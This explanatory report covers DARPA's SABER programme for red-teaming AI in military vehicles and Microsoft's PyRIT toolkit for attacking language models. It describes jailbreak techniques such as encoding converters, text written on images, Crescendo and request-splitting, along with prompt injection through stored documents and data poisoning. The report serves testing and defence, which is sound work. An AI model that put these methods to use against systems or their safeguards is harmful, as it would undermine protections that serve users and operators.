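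SABER covers only discriminative AI, which interprets data, for example by deciding whether a shape in a camera image is a rock or a person. DARPA told a prospective bidder that language models were out of scope. Bastian explained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that companies were already testing generative AI but were not looking at older kinds of machine learning inside battlefield systems. That was a reasonable division of labour in 2025, but a permanent team built on SABER would need other tools for chatbots. One such tool is ARGUS, a red-teaming platform that the Army developed itself and presented at a forum described in the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026).

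### A truck and a drone

DARPA plans to attack two vehicles, both of a type that could enter service within one to three years.

One target is an uncrewed ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain to a destination. One bidder assumed in a question that this was the vehicle from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, and the agency did not correct the assumption. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The red team wants to reduce the vehicle's average speed, which its owners want to raise.

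The other is a small helicopter-style drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission. Its developers are adding AI so that it can finish the mission even if an enemy jams the link to its human operator. The red team tries to make more of these missions fail. The drone will probably have only cameras, so the attackers have fewer sensors to deceive, but it can approach from any direction. A ground vehicle takes more predictable paths, which makes it easier to decide where to put a deceptive object.

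Bastian argues that the two vehicles differ enough that methods effective on both should also work on new systems. Two is a small sample for this claim. Both vehicles are also mobile and rely heavily on cameras, so methods that work on them may not work on a fixed radar station or software that sorts intercepted messages.

### Four kinds of attack

DARPA groups the attacks under the acronym PACE, for physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare. In a physical attack, the red team changes what the sensors detect, for example by placing a printed pattern in the vehicle's path. Adversarial AI attacks use knowledge of how models work to find inputs that cause errors or to extract information about the model. Cyber attackers break into the computers that store the training data or run the model. Electronic warfare means transmitting signals that corrupt sensor data.

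A real enemy would combine these four kinds of attack, and DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain. A team might break into a computer to learn about the model, then use that knowledge to design a better physical deception. According to Bastian's slides, nobody had combined all four before.

The slides also mark eight places where an attacker could interfere, from the terrain and the sensors, through the stored data and the training process, to the model running on the vehicle. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". Sinha and colleagues made a similar complaint about AI red teams in general.

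DARPA adds the restriction that every attack must work through the AI. A team may break into a computer to alter the model so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This keeps the research on the part that existing cyber teams don't cover. A vehicle that did well in SABER could still be easy to hijack through ordinary hacking, so a permanent team would have to drop the restriction before telling a commander that the vehicle was safe to use.

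### Who does what

| Group | Members | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Attack developers | Several contractors | Find or build techniques for attacking AI |
| Integrator | One contractor | Combine the techniques into a single toolkit |
| Blue teams | Existing DARPA and government research projects | Supply the vehicles and support the experiments |
| Government team | Research centres, national laboratories and other government experts | Plan the exercises, carry out the attacks, measure the effects and record the methods |

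The contractors and the government team together form the red team. Bidders could offer a single speciality because DARPA intended to assemble the full range of skills itself.

The government team designs the exercise, attacks the vehicle and then judges how well the attack went, which is an awkward mix of duties. In the medical pilot and the prompt injection contest, the people who attacked the models did not run the event. SABER's main measure of success also applies to the government team, so the team has an interest in a good score. Another body, such as DOT&E, could check the measurements, though DARPA's published plan does not appear to require this.

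Everyone attending an exercise needs a SECRET clearance or higher, and each lead contractor needs at least three cleared US citizens in key management posts. When a bidder asked about using crowdsourced testers spread across the country, DARPA replied that the work would take place on site, "making distributed operations tough". The clearest practical advantage of a permanent team over a crowd is that it can more easily meet these requirements. Clearing people and approving rooms for secret work can take months, which makes little sense for a two-week contest but is worthwhile for several years of testing.

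### How an assessment would run

The red team prepares for four months, spends nine months on the ground vehicle and nine on the drone, and writes up its work in the last two months. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments of about a week each, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point.

DARPA has not published an account of any experiment, but its documents contain enough detail to outline a hypothetical one. In this example, the red team is preparing for its third week with the ground vehicle.

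The government team first chooses the course and the scenario, and decides how much the attackers may know. By default, the attackers start without passwords, the model's weights or a back door planted in a sensor. But DARPA plans to vary their access, from "white-box", where they can inspect the model, through "black-box", where they see only its inputs and outputs, to "hidden-box", which presumably means they see even less. Comparing these conditions would show how much protection the military gets from keeping a model secret.

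Meanwhile the contractors work at their own sites with a general description of the vehicle and perhaps a substitute for it. One might be making an object that the vehicle's software is meant to mistake for an obstacle. The integrator checks whether the object is likely to work at the distances and angles and in the weather expected on the course, and adjusts it if not.

On site, the blue team first runs the vehicle without interference, and the government team records its speed. The government team then sets up the attack, with the contractors there to adjust their tools. The attackers can learn from one run to the next, but they are not allowed to discuss the runs with the blue team. A human supervises the vehicle, so an attack that the supervisor notices and corrects may achieve nothing. DARPA also planned to experiment with how hard the attacks were to spot.

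Some attacks take longer than a week. The test site includes a working system for retraining the model, so the red team can try to slip corrupted data into it and see whether a later version of the model drives worse. DARPA would not promise bidders that the blue team would train on the corrupted data, which is realistic because an enemy could not count on that either.

Afterwards, the government team compares the runs with and without the attack, estimates the risk to a real operation and writes up the methods for other testers. It also gives feedback to the blue team, but SABER does not cover defence, so the vehicle's developers have to make any repairs themselves. The next experiment could show whether a repair worked, and DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) promises "more than just one-off verifications". But the red team's formal goal in that experiment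 is to attack more effectively than before, not to recheck each old finding.

This sort of field attack is normally the last stage of testing. Bastian's slides list six stages of Pentagon cybersecurity testing. Testers first work out what security a system needs and where an enemy could attack it. They then look for weaknesses with the owner's help, and later attack the system as an enemy would. For AI, his slides show three rudimentary stages and no adversarial testing. A permanent team would need to work on all six stages, because it is much cheaper to find a weakness in a design than in a finished truck.

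### Measuring the red team

SABER's main measure is a score for the effectiveness of the red team:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

Here P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If an attack cuts the average speed from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and money needed to prepare and deliver the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The weights a, b and c add to one and reflect how much each factor matters in a given operation. A more damaging, quicker or cheaper attack scores higher.

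With equal weights, a P of 0.6, a T of 0.5 and a C of 0.4, the score is 2. The red team sets a baseline with existing tools in the first experiment and is supposed to beat it by 10%, 20% and finally 40% in the next three. In this example, it has to reach 2.8 in the last experiment. It could do that without slowing the vehicle any further, by cutting T and C from a combined 0.9 to about 0.47. That would be worth knowing, because an enemy is more likely to use a cheap attack, but the higher score would not mean the team had found a new weakness.

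The ranking of attacks depends on the weights. With equal weights, an attack that cost nothing, took no time and did nothing would score 3, better than the real attack in the example. With 80% of the weight on damage and 10% each on time and cost, doing nothing would score 1.25 and the real attack about 1.75, which ranks them correctly. DARPA does not appear to have published the weights it chose.

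Even with good weights, the score is a poor test of SABER's hypothesis. By the ninth month, the red team has better tools, but it has also attacked the same vehicle in three earlier experiments, so some of its improvement would come from practice. DARPA could separate the two effects by bringing in a second team with the same practice but only the old tools, though nothing in its published plan suggests that it will. The distinction matters less for a permanent team, which would have both the tools and the practice, but another service deciding whether to buy the toolkit would want to know how much of the improvement came from the tools.

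Bastian's slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk. A lower value would indicate higher risk, because 1/R falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging.

### Contracts, but no public results

At least three companies have SABER contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports two February 2026 contracts, $3.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. None of the announcements identifies the integrator.

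DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025. If the 24 months began with the February contracts instead, the experiments on the ground vehicle would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the programme would end in January 2028. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of any experiment or results.

The silence is hard to interpret. Much of the work is secret, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so the red team may have finished two or three experiments without outsiders hearing of it. The programme may equally be running late. SABER is evidence of how the Pentagon thinks a permanent AI red team should work, but it has not yet shown that such a team finds more flaws than a temporary one.

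### Too few people, who know the system too well

Military cyber red teams have been short of staff for years. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, its review of the 2017 fiscal year, described a continuing shortage of certified teams that could realistically imitate an enemy. The office later reported that many cyber operators were leaving for high-paying jobs that let them work from home. It recommended better pay, faster hiring and more automation. An AI red team needs people who understand both models and military systems, and they are presumably even harder to keep.

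A weak red team may be worse than none if commanders trust it. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) warned that the gap between the Pentagon's red teams and hostile states was widening, and that unrepresentative tests could give users "a false sense of confidence". A permanent AI team that repeats last year's attacks would create the same problem, because its reports would look as official as a better team's.

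DARPA aims to store as much of the skill as possible in tools and written methods, so that it is not lost when staff leave. Bastian hopes to eventually have an automated agent that takes a description of a system and recommends ways to attack it. The agent would help a small team cover more systems, but it would also tend to recommend attacks that have worked before. The toolkit will quickly become outdated unless someone keeps adding to it.

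Familiarity with the system is useful at first. A team that has tested a vehicle for two years knows which sensors give trouble and can go straight to the parts that changed in the latest update. Over time, though, the developers also get to know the team. They may train the model on the patterns the team likes to use, and the vehicle will then pass its tests without being much safer against anyone else. The best remedy is probably to bring in outsiders from time to time, including some of the people who stand out in public contests. The team may also start to rely on inside knowledge that an enemy would not have, and DARPA's varied levels of access help with that problem.

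Places for a team to practise are also in short supply. In his 2025 slides, Bastian said that the department had no testing ground where an AI red team could combine physical and digital attacks. More recently, DOT&E listed cyber, electromagnetic warfare and uncrewed systems, all of which SABER needs, among the areas where the department has to close gaps in its testing.

### Who can abolish the team?

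A permanent team depends on the organisation that pays for it. TSMO belongs to the part of the Army that supplies equipment for training and testing. Its commander, Brig. Gen. Christine Beeler, said at the March 2026 ceremony that the new structure would help to get equipment to soldiers faster. TSMO does not own the vehicles it would test, but it answers to the service that wants them in use. The connection is even closer in SABER, where DARPA pays the attackers and also funds some of the projects that supply their targets. This can matter even if nobody suppresses a report, because a team that keeps causing delays may have its budget reduced.

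DOT&E is supposed to be the independent check, but it has been vulnerable too. In June 2025, a House committee asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to explain why he had ordered cuts to the office when the need for independent testing was growing (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*).

Congress then put some protection into the annual defence authorisation act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW* (2025). Section 1507 covers cyber assessment and red-team capabilities that the National Security Agency has certified and that support operational testing. According to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025), a law firm summary that predates the signing, the department may not eliminate, consolidate or reduce these capabilities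 unless the secretary first sends Congress a detailed justification covering the cost, the workforce and the effect on operations.

It is doubtful that this protects AI red teams. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1507 as covering "cyber assessment capabilities or red teams", without mentioning AI. Other sections of the act deal with AI, including one that requires a security policy for AI systems and another that sets up a group to write standards for assessing models. Neither appears to protect a red team from closure.

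An AI team could still qualify if it were part of a certified cyber team. TSMO's red team probably qualifies, so any AI work it takes on might gain some protection. But it is unclear whether dropping only the AI work would count as reducing a capability. It is also unclear whether the recent staff cuts would count, since Horton said the office had fewer people but could do the same job, and whether those cuts came before or after the law.

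A separate AI team has a more basic problem with certification. The Pentagon set out the scope and authority of cyber red teams in a May 2024 instruction (Edwards, 2024), but Bastian found in 2025 that no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. If that is still true, a new AI team could not easily get the certification that the protection depends on.

Section 904 of the same act may help AI testing more. It restricts cuts to several of DOT&E's programmes, including the Cyber Assessment Program, which in the 2023 fiscal year was already working on methods for testing AI. The secretary must justify any cut to Congress and then wait 30 days before making it. But this protection ends on 30 September 2027, about four months before SABER would finish if it started in February 2026.

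## How does PyRIT attack a model with thousands of prompts?

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is a free toolkit for attacking AI systems. Microsoft's AI red team wrote it and maintains it with outside contributors. A tester gives it goals, such as getting a hospital's assistant to reveal another patient's record. PyRIT turns each goal into many differently worded prompts, sends them to the system under test, uses a scorer to judge the replies and saves everything in a database. This saves a small permanent team most of the typing, but someone still has to choose the goals and check the judgements.

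### From scripts to version 1.2.1

Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). In 2021 the company released Counterfit, which automated attacks on older kinds of machine learning. When it announced PyRIT, Microsoft (2024) explained that Counterfit did not suit models that write text, because both the principles behind the systems and the ways to attack them had changed. PyRIT, the replacement, began in 2022 as a collection of scripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Releases Red Teaming Tool for Generative AI*, and became public on 22 February 2024.

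A script written for one job is hard to reuse. Testing ten ways of disguising a prompt on five chatbots would take 50 such scripts, one for each combination. PyRIT splits the work into parts that can be combined freely, so the same job needs only ten disguises and five connections. Lopez Munoz and colleagues (2024) described six such parts in *PyRIT*. Microsoft has since renamed or divided several of them, so older guides can confuse newcomers.

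| Part | Job | Earlier name |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | States what the tester wants the system to do wrong | Seed prompt, until version 0.10.0 |
| Seed prompt | Supplies the text to send, before any rewriting | Same |
| Converter | Rewrites or disguises the prompt | PromptConverter, until version 1.0.0 |
| Target | Receives the prompt | Same |
| Attack | Runs the other parts in order | Orchestrator, in the 2024 paper |
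| Technique | Stores an attack with its settings, so that a tester can pick it by name | Strategy, until version 1.0.0 |
| Scorer | Judges the reply | Same |
| Memory | Records every exchange | Same |

PyRIT version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. By early December the current release was 1.2.1. Version 1.0.0 dropped support for the old names and changed how its memory stores conversations. Teams therefore have to convert results from earlier versions before comparing them with new ones.

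According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, the command pyrit_scan runs a whole series of attacks unattended, while pyrit_shell lets a tester run them interactively and compare the results. Programmers can also combine PyRIT's parts in their own Python code. CoPyRIT, the graphical interface, runs in a web browser and suits people who want to type their own attacks. A tester can split a conversation at any reply and try two different continuations. Colleagues can read the saved conversation but must copy it before adding anything, which protects the original record.

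Microsoft also sells access to PyRIT's methods through its cloud service. It announced a preview of the AI Red Teaming Agent in April 2025 (Microsoft, *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*, 2025) and extended it to AI agents in November (Microsoft, 2025). However, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) examines gaps in PyRIT's coverage of agents.

### Objectives and seed prompts

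An objective describes the result a tester wants, and a seed prompt is one way of asking for it. In an example from Microsoft's *Releases*, the objective is to get the model to tell an offensive joke, and the prompt might be a sad story about a late grandmother who used to tell such jokes. Before version 0.10.0, PyRIT used the same kind of entry for both, which made it hard to try several stories for one objective. If a tester supplies no prompt, most attacks send the objective itself.

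PyRIT's scorer compares the model's reply with the objective. Microsoft advises testers to make objectives specific, because a vague request often draws an abstract reply that the model's safety training allows, which makes it hard to judge whether the attack worked. For a medical assistant, "recommends more than the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a child weighing ten kilograms" would be a much better objective than "gives dangerous advice", because two people reading the same reply would nearly always agree on the score.

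PyRIT comes with collections of objectives on subjects such as violence, harassment and leaks of confidential information. A military user would have to write many objectives of its own, since a public collection is unlikely to cover a particular targeting tool or the abbreviations in its reports.

### Converters

A converter changes a prompt before PyRIT sends it. Some follow a fixed rule. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "allergy" becomes "nyyretl". Others put the text into a Word document or write it across an image. Testers can also stack converters, for instance by translating a prompt and then encoding the translation.

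Such simple disguises can work because a model may have learned to refuse a request in plain English without learning to refuse the same request in code. But the model must be able to read the code. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, larger models often understand encodings such as Base64, which represents data as a string of ordinary characters, while smaller ones may not. Testing a small model with Base64 would therefore probably waste time, and a more capable model can be open to more attacks.

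Another kind of converter uses a language model to reword the prompt, perhaps in a hundred ways. The results are closer to what real people type, but each rewording requires an extra call to that model, may differ from one run to the next, and may change the prompt's meaning. A tester who asks for a politer version of a prompt could get one that no longer contains a harmful request, and the system under test would then pass too easily.

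### Targets

PyRIT's documentation calls whatever receives the prompt a target. In many tests, the target is a bare model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Microsoft's *PyRIT* also lists ways to reach a complete application, such as through an ordinary web connection or by controlling a browser. Attacking the complete application is usually more informative because it also tests the software around the model.

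PyRIT can target things other than AI systems. To test prompt injection, it can put a document containing hidden instructions into a storage account and then ask an assistant to read it. The storage account and the assistant are both targets. Microsoft gives this as one reason for letting an attack have several targets.

### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

A single-turn attack sends one prompt and scores one reply. It uses few resources and is easy to run in bulk, because no prompt depends on the reply to another. It is also easy to repeat exactly, which helps a team check whether an update has fixed a problem.

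In most multi-turn attacks, PyRIT uses a second model to attack the system under test. The attacker reads the latest reply and writes the next prompt, while a scorer, often a third model, decides whether the attack has reached its objective. The loop looks roughly like this:

```
history = empty
last_score = none

repeat up to max_turns times:
    prompt = attacker writes(objective, history, last_score)
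    prompt = converters rewrite(prompt)
    reply  = target answers(history, prompt)
    score  = scorer judges(objective, reply)

    save prompt, reply and score in memory
    add prompt and reply to history
    last_score = score

    if score is "objective achieved":
        return "success"

return "failure"
```

The default limit is ten turns, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes several variations on the loop. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the objective. If the target refuses, the attack goes back a step and tries a different approach. Tree of Attacks with Pruning explores several lines of attack, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. Some multi-turn attacks need no attacking model, including one that divides a request across several messages so that no single message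 looks unsafe.

Conversations tend to draw out harmful replies more reliably than single prompts, but they take more requests and give the models more text to process. In *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*, the security company NCC Group monitored the traffic between PyRIT and its models and counted three requests per turn. A ten-turn conversation would therefore need up to 30 requests, compared with two for sending and scoring a single prompt. At each turn, PyRIT also sends the attacking model the whole conversation so far, so that it can learn from failed attempts. Over ten turns, this adds up to 45 earlier exchanges, counting repeats.

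Most commercial models won't write a prompt meant to extract bomb-making instructions, so Microsoft recommends using an unfiltered model as the attacker. Its own red team has used uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4, which few other organisations are likely to have. NCC Group used a small open model. A weak attacker might fail where a strong one would succeed, which would make the system under test look safer. PyRIT can check for this by running the same objectives with several attackers and comparing their success rates.

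### Scorers

A scorer can be a simple program that checks whether a filter blocked the prompt, or a model that answers a true-or-false question about the reply, sorts it into a category or rates it on a scale. PyRIT can convert a rating into a true-or-false result by applying a threshold. Without a scorer, PyRIT records the result as "undetermined", as Microsoft's *Attack Configuration* shows with a harmless request for a cocktail recipe.

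Microsoft's documentation also includes a sample attack that shows why the verdicts need checking. The objective was to get step-by-step instructions for picking a lock. After two turns, the scorer gave the reply the highest possible rating and declared success, listing historical background and ethical practices among its merits. But the reply was largely a survey of lockpicking tools and their history, and an expert might have rated it much lower.

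Scoring mistakes matter more in a conversation than in a single-turn test. If the scorer wrongly reports success, PyRIT stops and may never reach the harmful reply. If the scorer misses a real success, the attacker continues and changes an approach that was working.

Another sample attack in the same documentation uses one model as both target and scorer. This keeps the sample short, but it would be a bad choice for a real test, because the flaw that leads a model to write a harmful reply may also lead it to score that reply as harmless.

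People can take over parts of the work, mainly editing the attacker's prompt and deciding the final score, according to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, an interview with the PyRIT engineer Roman Lutz. A team might use a model to score routine replies and send the doubtful ones to a specialist.

### Memory

PyRIT's memory is a database, either a file on the tester's computer or a shared one in Microsoft's cloud. It stores each prompt before and after conversion, along with the reply and the score, so a reviewer can see what a Base64 string originally said and check whether a rewording changed the request. Testers can also label each run with the name of the operation and the person responsible, then search by those labels.

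The memory also lets PyRIT restart after a network failure without repeating finished attacks. But it accumulates harmful prompts and replies, and possibly leaked data, so Rubinlake recommends keeping it in an isolated environment with controlled access. This would be essential for a military system, because a database of every attack that has worked against the system would be very useful to an enemy.

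### How the numbers grow

PyRIT calls a ready-made series of attacks a scenario. A scenario usually tries each chosen technique on each chosen objective, so the number of attacks is the number of techniques multiplied by the number of objectives. Microsoft's *Scenarios* documentation from June 2026 listed ten scenarios, including tests for leaks, scams and how a model treats users in a mental health crisis.

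With PyRIT's standard settings, one general scenario runs at most 84 attacks. It takes up to four objectives from each of seven collections, or up to 28 in all, then tries two techniques on each objective and also sends it unchanged for comparison. A tester reaches thousands by adding objectives, techniques or repeats.

Trying every technique on every objective can waste many requests on techniques that don't work against a particular system. PyRIT also has an adaptive scenario, which mostly chooses techniques that have done well so far but occasionally tries others. By default, it makes up to three attempts per objective. The adaptive scenario should find successful attacks with fewer requests, but it makes the techniques harder to compare because PyRIT doesn't try them all on the same objectives.

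### One prompt out of a thousand

Suppose a military hospital is considering an AI assistant that summarises clinical notes, and a red team writes 20 objectives for testing it. Eight cover omissions, such as leaving out a recorded allergy, and six cover inventions, such as adding a diagnosis that isn't in the note. Three cover leaks of another patient's details, and three cover instructions hidden in a note.

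The team writes one seed prompt for each of its 20 objectives and uses converters to rewrite each one in ten ways, which gives 200 different prompts. PyRIT sends each rewritten prompt five times because the assistant's replies vary, for a total of 1,000 prompts. Sending the 20 original prompts five times each, to see whether the rewriting makes any difference, would add another 100.

Some rewritten prompts might use codes such as ROT13 or other disguises an attacker might try. For this assistant, it would probably be more useful to imitate ordinary users, with spelling mistakes, medical shorthand or a mixture of languages, because few medics would ask for a summary in code.

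One of the 20 objectives is "The summary omits the penicillin allergy recorded in the note." Its seed prompt contains a fictional note about a soldier with an infected leg wound, followed by a request for a two-line summary for the next shift. The note mentions the allergy once, about halfway down.

A converter rewords the request in the shorthand of a hurried medic, and the team has to make sure that the converter doesn't change the note. If it shortened the note and dropped the allergy, the team would blame the assistant for the converter's mistake. PyRIT stores the prompt before and after conversion, so a reviewer who compared the two could find the error later.

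PyRIT then sends the converted prompt to a test copy of the assistant. The reply describes the wound and the plan for antibiotics but doesn't mention the allergy.

The team uses a model as the scorer and asks it whether the reply fails to report the allergy. A simple program that searches the reply for the word "penicillin" would be fast but less reliable. It would wrongly report an omission if the summary used the abbreviation "PCN", and it would miss the more serious error of stating that the patient had no penicillin allergy. In this case, the scorer returns "true", which means that the attack reached its objective.

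PyRIT stores this score and the model's explanation with the prompt, the reply and the team's labels. A clinician can later open the record in CoPyRIT, read the note and the summary together, and decide whether the scorer was right. If so, the team has a finding, though how serious it is may depend on whether the next shift would see the allergy recorded elsewhere.

PyRIT sends the same prompt four more times. The team should save the reworded text and reuse it, because a converter that uses a model might reword the prompt differently each time. If it did, the five replies would come from five different prompts, and the team couldn't tell whether the assistant was inconsistent or had reacted to the wording.

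With single-turn attacks, the test needs 1,000 requests to the assistant and 1,000 to the scorer, plus up to 200 for the rewritings. If sending and scoring each prompt took ten seconds, and PyRIT ran four at a time, it would finish in about 42 minutes. A person who spent half a minute on each reply would need more than eight hours to read them all. The same test could require 30,000 requests if each prompt became a ten-turn conversation.

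A thousand prompts written for 20 objectives test only 20 kinds of failure. If nobody on the team has thought that a summary might confuse the left leg with the right, none of the objectives will cover that error. Even for those 20, the attack success rate means little until someone has checked the scorer's accuracy.

### What Microsoft's red team learned

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the number of new products and the growing range of risks had made fully manual testing impractical. PyRIT helped the team find serious weaknesses faster and cover more of the possible risks. It automated the repetitive work of varying prompts, running known attacks and sorting replies. It also made repeated sending of the same prompt practical, so the team could estimate how often that prompt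 causes a failure.

Microsoft's most specific claim, made in the 2024 announcement, is that its team tested a Copilot assistant by generating several thousand malicious prompts and scoring the replies in hours instead of weeks. Lopez Munoz and colleagues also describe a test of Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft models, with more than a thousand prompts. Both accounts come from PyRIT's developers, and neither includes a controlled comparison of teams with and without the tool. It is easy to believe that PyRIT saves time in sending and sorting prompts, but less clear how much sooner it would help a team find a weakness that nobody had thought of.

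Microsoft has never presented PyRIT as a replacement for manual red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues want people to choose what to attack by first considering the harm a failure could cause. The same model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patient records. PyRIT could send the same prompts in both cases, but an invented detail that is welcome in a story is dangerous in a summary of patient records.

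People also devised the more complicated attacks. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to find some of the application's internal functions. It then used prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to steal private data. The testers wrote the injected prompts by hand. Software could repeat the attack afterwards, but a person first had to see that the three steps could be combined.

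Another operation found a flaw that had little to do with AI. A video-processing application used an outdated component, and a specially made video file could make it contact internal services that outsiders couldn't normally reach. Sending thousands of text prompts to the model would not have revealed this flaw, which supports Sinha and colleagues' argument that red teams should attack the ordinary software as well as the model.

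Some attacks are easy to automate once a person has thought of them. Microsoft's testers found that one model usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same instructions appeared on an image. PyRIT has a converter that writes text on images, so other teams can now try this attack on many models.

Judging the replies also requires people. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that model scorers work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity. In several operations they had to ask experts. This is a serious limitation for the hospital in the example, because a model is least able to judge the replies that most need an accurate score.

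Even a simple judgement may need a person to make it. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times without specifying anyone's sex, then labelled the people in the pictures by hand. For chatbots that talk to distressed users, it worked with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for what counts as a harmful reply. A scorer can apply such guidelines once people have written them.

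Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest that a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who deliberately provoked it. That supports the approach of the Pentagon's medical pilot, whose testers imitated real clinical work. PyRIT can test for such failures, but only if the team writes ordinary requests as well as attacks.

Even with automation, people still have to set up the test, which can take considerable work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that testers spend too much effort building workflows, and proposes an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and assembles the attacks itself. Because the paper promotes such an agent, it may exaggerate how laborious the older tools are. But Rubinlake also concludes that choosing PyRIT's objectives, targets and scorers takes security expertise.

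### PyRIT, garak and pass-or-fail tests

PyRIT differs from two simpler kinds of tool. The first is garak, another free program, which has a fixed library of probes, each aimed at a known type of weakness. A tester chooses which probes to run on a model, so garak is convenient for a quick check or for comparing several models. PyRIT takes more work but is better suited to following up a promising reply. The difference has narrowed, since PyRIT now has a scenario that mimics garak's encoding probe, and version 1.0.0 added other techniques from garak. The second kind, a pass-or-fail test suite, checks whether a system still meets a set of requirements after each update. In the suite that Giskard's *Tune a Scan Run* describes, each test contains a message or short conversation and the checks that the reply must pass. Developers can save the suite and run it unchanged on another system, as Giskard's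 *How the Scan Works* explains. But a language model judges the replies, so the same suite may give different results on different days. For the same reason, Rubinlake warns against letting PyRIT block a software release automatically, and recommends running it overnight and having a security engineer review the findings.

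## What does a success rate from automated attacks tell you?

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the scorer counts as having worked. If a red team uses PyRIT to send 1,000 prompts to the hospital's note-summarising assistant and the scorer flags 30 of the replies, the rate is 3%. The rate depends on the scorer's mistakes, the number of tries and the team's choice of prompts as well as on the assistant, so it is not the chance that the assistant will fail a patient.

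The success rate also depends on what the team counts. The 1,000 prompts come from 20 objectives, with 50 prompts for each. If the 30 flagged replies belong to 12 different objectives, the team could correctly report either 3% of prompts or 60% of objectives. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published "attack success rates" usually count objectives, despite the name.

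### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

A scorer can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm by flagging a good reply. Suppose clinicians check a sample of replies and find that the scorer catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good replies. Because nearly all the replies are good, even a 2% rate produces about 20 false alarms per 1,000 replies.

Epidemiologists have a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model scorers:

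true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of real failures caught − false alarm rate)

For the hospital, this gives (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%, so about 11 replies were real failures. The scorer flagged ten of them, and its other 20 flags were false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the 2% false alarm rate. At 1%, the true rate would be about 2.2%, and at 3% it would be zero. Above 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical screening, calls meaningless. Clinicians would also have to check many replies to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. If they checked 200 good replies and the scorer had flagged four, the real false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 5%.

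A weak scorer makes this worse, because as the share of failures it catches approaches its false alarm rate, the denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes very unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that a team can reuse a scorer's error rates on another model only by assuming that the scorer makes the same mistakes there.

With only 30 flagged replies, the clinicians could read them all and throw out the false alarms. Finding failures the scorer missed is harder. In this example, there is probably one real failure among the 970 unflagged replies, and a random check of 100 of them would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

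### How accurate are real scorers?

PyRIT's first scorers looked for particular words, such as "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. Microsoft then moved to language models. According to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), these models sometimes flagged replies that were off topic or only sounded dangerous, and they missed harmful content that came with polite disclaimers. To measure these errors, Microsoft had people grade several hundred replies.

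In Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, the scorer with the best overall balance agreed with people 83% of the time and caught 96% of successful attacks, but only 76% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply a false alarm rate of about 28%. With the same error rates, it would flag about 290 of the hospital's 1,000 replies, and about ten of those would be real failures. A larger share of its flags were correct in Microsoft's test because nearly half the replies there were successful attacks.

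This scorer checks only whether the model refused, and counts any other reply as a successful attack. It would be useless for the hospital, because an assistant that summarises notes rarely refuses, so nearly every good summary would count as a successful attack. Another of Microsoft's scorers judges whether the reply achieved the attack's objective. It had a false alarm rate of about 8%, but missed 30% of successful attacks. A second version, with the same type, model and temperature (the setting that controls randomness), missed 45%. The difference presumably comes from the scorer's instructions, so a report that names only the scorer's model omits important information.

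The developers of garak also measure the quality of their scorers, which they call detectors. Their *Detector Quality Metrics* says that some detectors have no measurements, and that models supplied some of the "correct" answers used to measure the others.

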